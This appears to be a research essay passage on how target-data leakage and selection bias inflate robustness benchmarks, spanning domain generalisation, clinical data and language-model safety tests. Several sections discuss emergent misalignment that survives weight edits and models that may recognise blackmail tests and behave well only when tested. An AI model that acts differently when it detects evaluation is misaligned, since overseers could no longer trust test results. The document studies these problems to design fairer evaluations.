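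Measurements inside the model could help when its answers show no misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified a small set of activation directions linked to misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the internal pattern re-formed within the directions the edit had cleared. These results come from one model, but they are a reason not to assume that an edit has removed the behaviour.

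### Why nobody can list the contexts to try

A developer can run some of these tests without target data, because the contexts they restore come from the training data. This works if someone knows what was wrong with those data. If a large dataset contained a few insecure programs that nobody had noticed, nobody would have a reason to test the model with ordinary questions in a code-like format. Dubiński and colleagues think developers are unlikely to guess such cues, and that an exhaustive search may not be practical.

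Knowing the harmful examples isn't enough to list every trigger either. The triggers found so far include prompts that mean the opposite of those examples and prompts that share only a few words with them, and they differ between copies of the same model. A measure based on activations could rank candidate prompts by risk, but someone would first have to supply the candidates without knowing what users will write.

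The developer also cannot tell how much a known trigger matters. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt looks like code might almost never do so in a recipe app, but could do so constantly in a coding assistant.

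## Whether the tests let in information about the target

A researcher can train a model without any target data and still use the target to decide which model to publish. The published score is then too high for a developer who has to make the same decision without the target. Information about the target can get into a test in at least five ways:

- **Settings chosen on the target.** A researcher tries several learning rates or penalty weights and keeps the one that does best on the target.
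- **The best variant for each task.** A paper tests several versions of a method and reports whichever did best on each task.
- **Repeated work against one test.** Researchers improve a method over months and check every version on the same held-out data.
- **Target-like material in pretraining.** The original model has already seen data much like the target.
- **Scenarios that the designers knew.** Kramár and colleagues, for example, knew that long prompts would be the problem when they designed their probe.

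### How much selection adds by chance

Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 60% on the target, and a researcher tests each one on 600 target images. Each result has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 600) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 20 results will be about 1.87 standard errors, or 3.7 points, above their average, although that method is no better than the others. On a fresh sample from the target, its expected accuracy is 60%.

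| Equally good methods compared | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

The lead is usually smaller in practice, because methods tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the lead among 20 methods would be 2.6 points. Using four times as many test images would halve the lead, except for any part that comes from random differences between training runs.

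Some published gains are of a similar size. For example, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1, 4.2 and 3.1 points on three DomainBed datasets. These gains may well be real, but to judge that, a reader needs the standard errors and the number of versions the researchers tried.

### Choosing settings on the target

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much accuracy researchers gain by choosing settings on the target instead of on held-out training data. They used two image datasets, each with six environments split into two groups of three. Choosing the best settings separately for each target raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. When all three targets in a group had to share the same settings, this gain shrank by 35% to 79%.

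An advantage of one point is small, but no method in DomainBed beat plain training by that much. Yu and colleagues also point out a way around DomainBed's rules. The benchmark draws settings at random from a fixed range, but a researcher can narrow this range after seeing which values work on the target. The target then influences the result even if every later step follows the rules.

### The clinical study

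The choice of settings matters much more when a spurious cue reverses in the target. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared plain training with seven domain generalisation methods on medical data. One task was to predict from the first 48 hours of intensive care records whether a patient would die in hospital. The models were trained on patients from three regions of the United States and tested on patients from the South. The other task was to diagnose chest X-rays, with training images from Boston and Stanford and test images from a hospital in Spain.

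Neither of the two rules for choosing settings used data from the target. One picked the model that did best on held-out patients from the training environments. The other picked the model that did best in a separate environment, such as a third American X-ray collection.

On the original X-rays, no method consistently beat plain training under either rule. The original intensive care data was a poor test, because a model with plain training did as well on patients from the South as a model trained on patients from the South.

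Zhang and colleagues then added a spurious cue to the intensive care records. The cue copied the correct answer but was made wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the environment used for selection and 90% in the target. The table shows each method's AUROC for predicting deaths.

| Method | Settings chosen on the training regions | Settings chosen on the separate environment |
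|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| Group DRO | 0.317 | 0.677 |
| IRM | 0.347 | 0.733 |
| CORAL | 0.359 | 0.689 |
| Gradient alignment | 0.400 | 0.683 |

Changing the selection rule raised the score for plain training by 0.37, about four times the largest gain from changing the method under the first rule. But the researchers had made the false copy useless in the separate environment, so selection favoured models that ignored it. A developer could set up such an environment only after guessing which cue would fail. Even with this help, every method did worse than plain training on records without the false copy, which scored about 0.87.

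Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on Colored MNIST. When they chose settings on the training environments, no method did significantly better than plain training, as DomainBed had found. The gains appeared only when they chose settings on the target. They say that most papers proposing these methods had chosen settings this way, which may explain why methods with good results on Colored MNIST did not help with the clinical data.

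Nobody seems to have repeated the clinical study directly. The closest later work is *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with the clinical study. It also used chest X-rays, but examined whether average scores hide failures. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some models that diagnosed patients better overall did worse on those with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

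### Benchmarks that cannot reward ignoring a cue

Information from the target makes a method look better than it is, but a badly chosen target can hide a real benefit. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is common. The paper focuses on accuracy on the line, the tendency of training and target accuracy to rise together. If they always do, a method that gives up a cue that is useful in training will lose accuracy on both, and the benchmark will rank it below plain training.

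In Colored MNIST, ignoring colour only helps if colour predicts the label correctly less than 75% of the time in the target. For the test to work, colour has to become less reliable than that, but its correlation with the label doesn't have to reverse.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition in general terms. A benchmark is reliable if the non-causal correlations either reverse in the target or become weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They then audited leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. The datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks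 for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

Stanford HAI gives the example of a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them. If the test images also came mostly from treated patients, the model would do well by relying on the tubes. But it could miss a collapsed lung in patients who had not yet been diagnosed, who most need the diagnosis.

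A clear line is therefore a reason to doubt a benchmark, but the absence of a line does not prove that the benchmark is good. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can also break the relation. A line can also come from averaging over very different examples. Salaudeen and colleagues, in their work on aggregation, found groups of target examples on which models with higher training accuracy did worse, and some groups made up more than half of the standard test set. Their algorithm searched for such groups, so finding some is not surprising, but the result is more convincing because the examples in a group had something recognisable in common, as the patients with pleural conditions did.

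This argument strengthens the objection that most of DomainBed does not test the problem these methods were designed for. But it can't explain all the disappointing results, because in the clinical experiment with the false copy, the cue did reverse, and still no method scored above 0.400 when the researchers chose settings on the training regions.

Choosing a better benchmark also takes some knowledge of the target. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another. They advise developers to rely on the benchmark most similar to their problem, but a developer without target data has to guess which one that is.

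### What the pretrained model already knows

Image researchers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yu and colleagues tested how much of the final accuracy comes from this pretraining. They compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Training only the last layer reached 67.9% accuracy on Office-Home, compared with 65.5% for fine-tuning the whole network. On the sketches in PACS, which look very different from photographs, last-layer training reached only 45.9%, while full fine-tuning reached 77.1%.

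When they started from a network pretrained on images without labels, fine-tuning the whole network did better on Office-Home too, at 57.3% compared with 43.4%. They conclude that the ImageNet labels had leaked information about the target, and recommend comparing methods on networks pretrained without labels. When they re-tested ten methods this way, the ranking changed.

Using a pretrained network in these tests is fair, since a developer can use the same one. But benchmark targets such as product photographs are common on the internet, and a developer's real target may not be. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tried to separate these two cases for CLIP, a type of model pretrained on images and their captions. Before fine-tuning CLIP, they measured how closely its representation of each test image matched its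 representation of the correct label. They used this measure to split five DomainBed datasets into well-matched and poorly matched images.

| Training | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that included target data | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood's advantage over plain training fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points, so pretraining does not explain all of it. But the gap between CLIPood and the model trained with target data grew from 6.3 to 18.7 points. The poorly matched images were also harder in general, since even the model trained with target data did worse on them. Teterwak and colleagues acknowledge that their dividing line was somewhat subjective, because they put it where accuracy began to rise.

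They also found that having a similar image in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. Accuracy depended more on whether the model had learned to connect such images with the right words. Removing near-copies of the test images from the pretraining data may therefore not be enough to make a test fair.

### Best-of-several results for language models

Comparisons of language-model methods have the same selection problem. Riché and colleagues chose the best of three prompts for some methods. They also tried three strengths of the divergence penalty in each setup and reported whichever gave the best trade-off in the final results. With a standard error of 2 points, the best of three equally good variants would appear 1.7 points above their average.

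Here the selection favoured the competing methods, which makes the good results for inoculation adapters more credible. The penalty came last even with this advantage. But Riché and colleagues also tested three kinds of adapter, each with different strengths. A developer can't expect to get the best of the three results on each task, because choosing the right adapter would require the test results.

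The standard errors can be too small. The emergent misalignment tests used 48 questions with ten answers each, and the confidence intervals for single setups are calculated as if all 480 answers were independent. If a fifth of the answers were misaligned, the standard error calculated this way would be about 1.8 points. But some questions produce misaligned answers more often than others. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the standard error would be about 3.5 points. The lead a method can gain by chance would also nearly double.

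The 48 questions had been public since 2025, so other teams could develop their methods against the same test. If researchers drop ideas that score badly and build on published ideas that scored well, their methods will gradually fit those questions, even if nobody breaks a rule. Testing on new questions could fix this, but collecting more answers to the same questions will not.

Some researchers have avoided using target data to choose settings. MOOD, for instance, sets the weight of its OOD score using only familiar conversations.

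### Tests that a model may recognise

Developers of safety training usually know which tests the model will face, and may train it on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did well on the blackmail tests but less well than later models in very different situations. It may have learned good behaviour only for that kind of scenario, or learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. A low blackmail rate is consistent with either explanation, and with a model that has learned not to blackmail anyone.

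Developers still have reason to include important situations in training, since a model trained only on minor decisions may not handle serious ones correctly. One suggestion is to train on a much wider range of decisions and settings, so that the model has no single pattern to associate with tests. But if a language model writes all the scenarios, they may still share a recognisable style.

A model may still recognise a test that is less like its training data, because very unusual scenarios can look artificial. GPT-5.2 hardly ever identified replayed conversations as tests, so they are a useful check on whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test. However, they rarely contain the situations that matter most.

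Good test results are better evidence of generalisation when the training data do not resemble the tests, because the results are less likely to come from the model learning what the tests look like. The advice conversations in *Teaching Claude Why* are an example of such data.

### Why developers need some held-out signal

Developers can reply that a complete ban on information about the target would make progress impossible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every method needs a rule for choosing its settings, and that any such rule needs data. In Colored MNIST, a rule that used only training data would reject the models that had learned to use shape.

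This reply is convincing, but it only shows that researchers need data from some shifted environment, which need not be the final target. The clinical study used a separate environment for this purpose. Setting one aside leaves fewer for training, which is a serious loss when there are few environments. The study had four X-ray collections and used one for selection and one for the final test, which left two for training. The extra environment helps only if it differs from the training data in roughly the way the target does.

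Researchers who use target data for selection should compare their method with other uses of the same data. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the target hospital's own data beat domain generalisation in almost all cases. For recognising pneumonia, for example, it reached an AUROC of 0.841, while the best domain generalisation method reached 0.756. If a method needs a few hundred labelled target examples to choose its settings, a fair baseline would be plain training that includes those examples.

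### A protocol for a fair test

A fair test of robustness to a spurious cue needs a target in which relying on that cue lowers accuracy. Given such a target, researchers can guard against each source of leakage:

1. **Settings chosen on the target.** Write down the range of settings and the selection rule before seeing any target results. Choose settings on the training data or on a separate development environment.
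2. **The best variant for each task.** Choose one variant of each method for all the tasks, and let every method try the same number of variants.
3. **Repeated work against one test.** Keep several targets that nobody uses during development. Test the final methods on them once, and report every result with a standard error.
4. **Target-like material in pretraining.** Report separate results for examples that the pretrained model already handles well and for those it does not. Where possible, include data created after pretraining ended.
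5. **Scenarios that the designers knew.** Once the method is final, have people who did not design it write new scenarios, and measure how often the model recognises them as tests.
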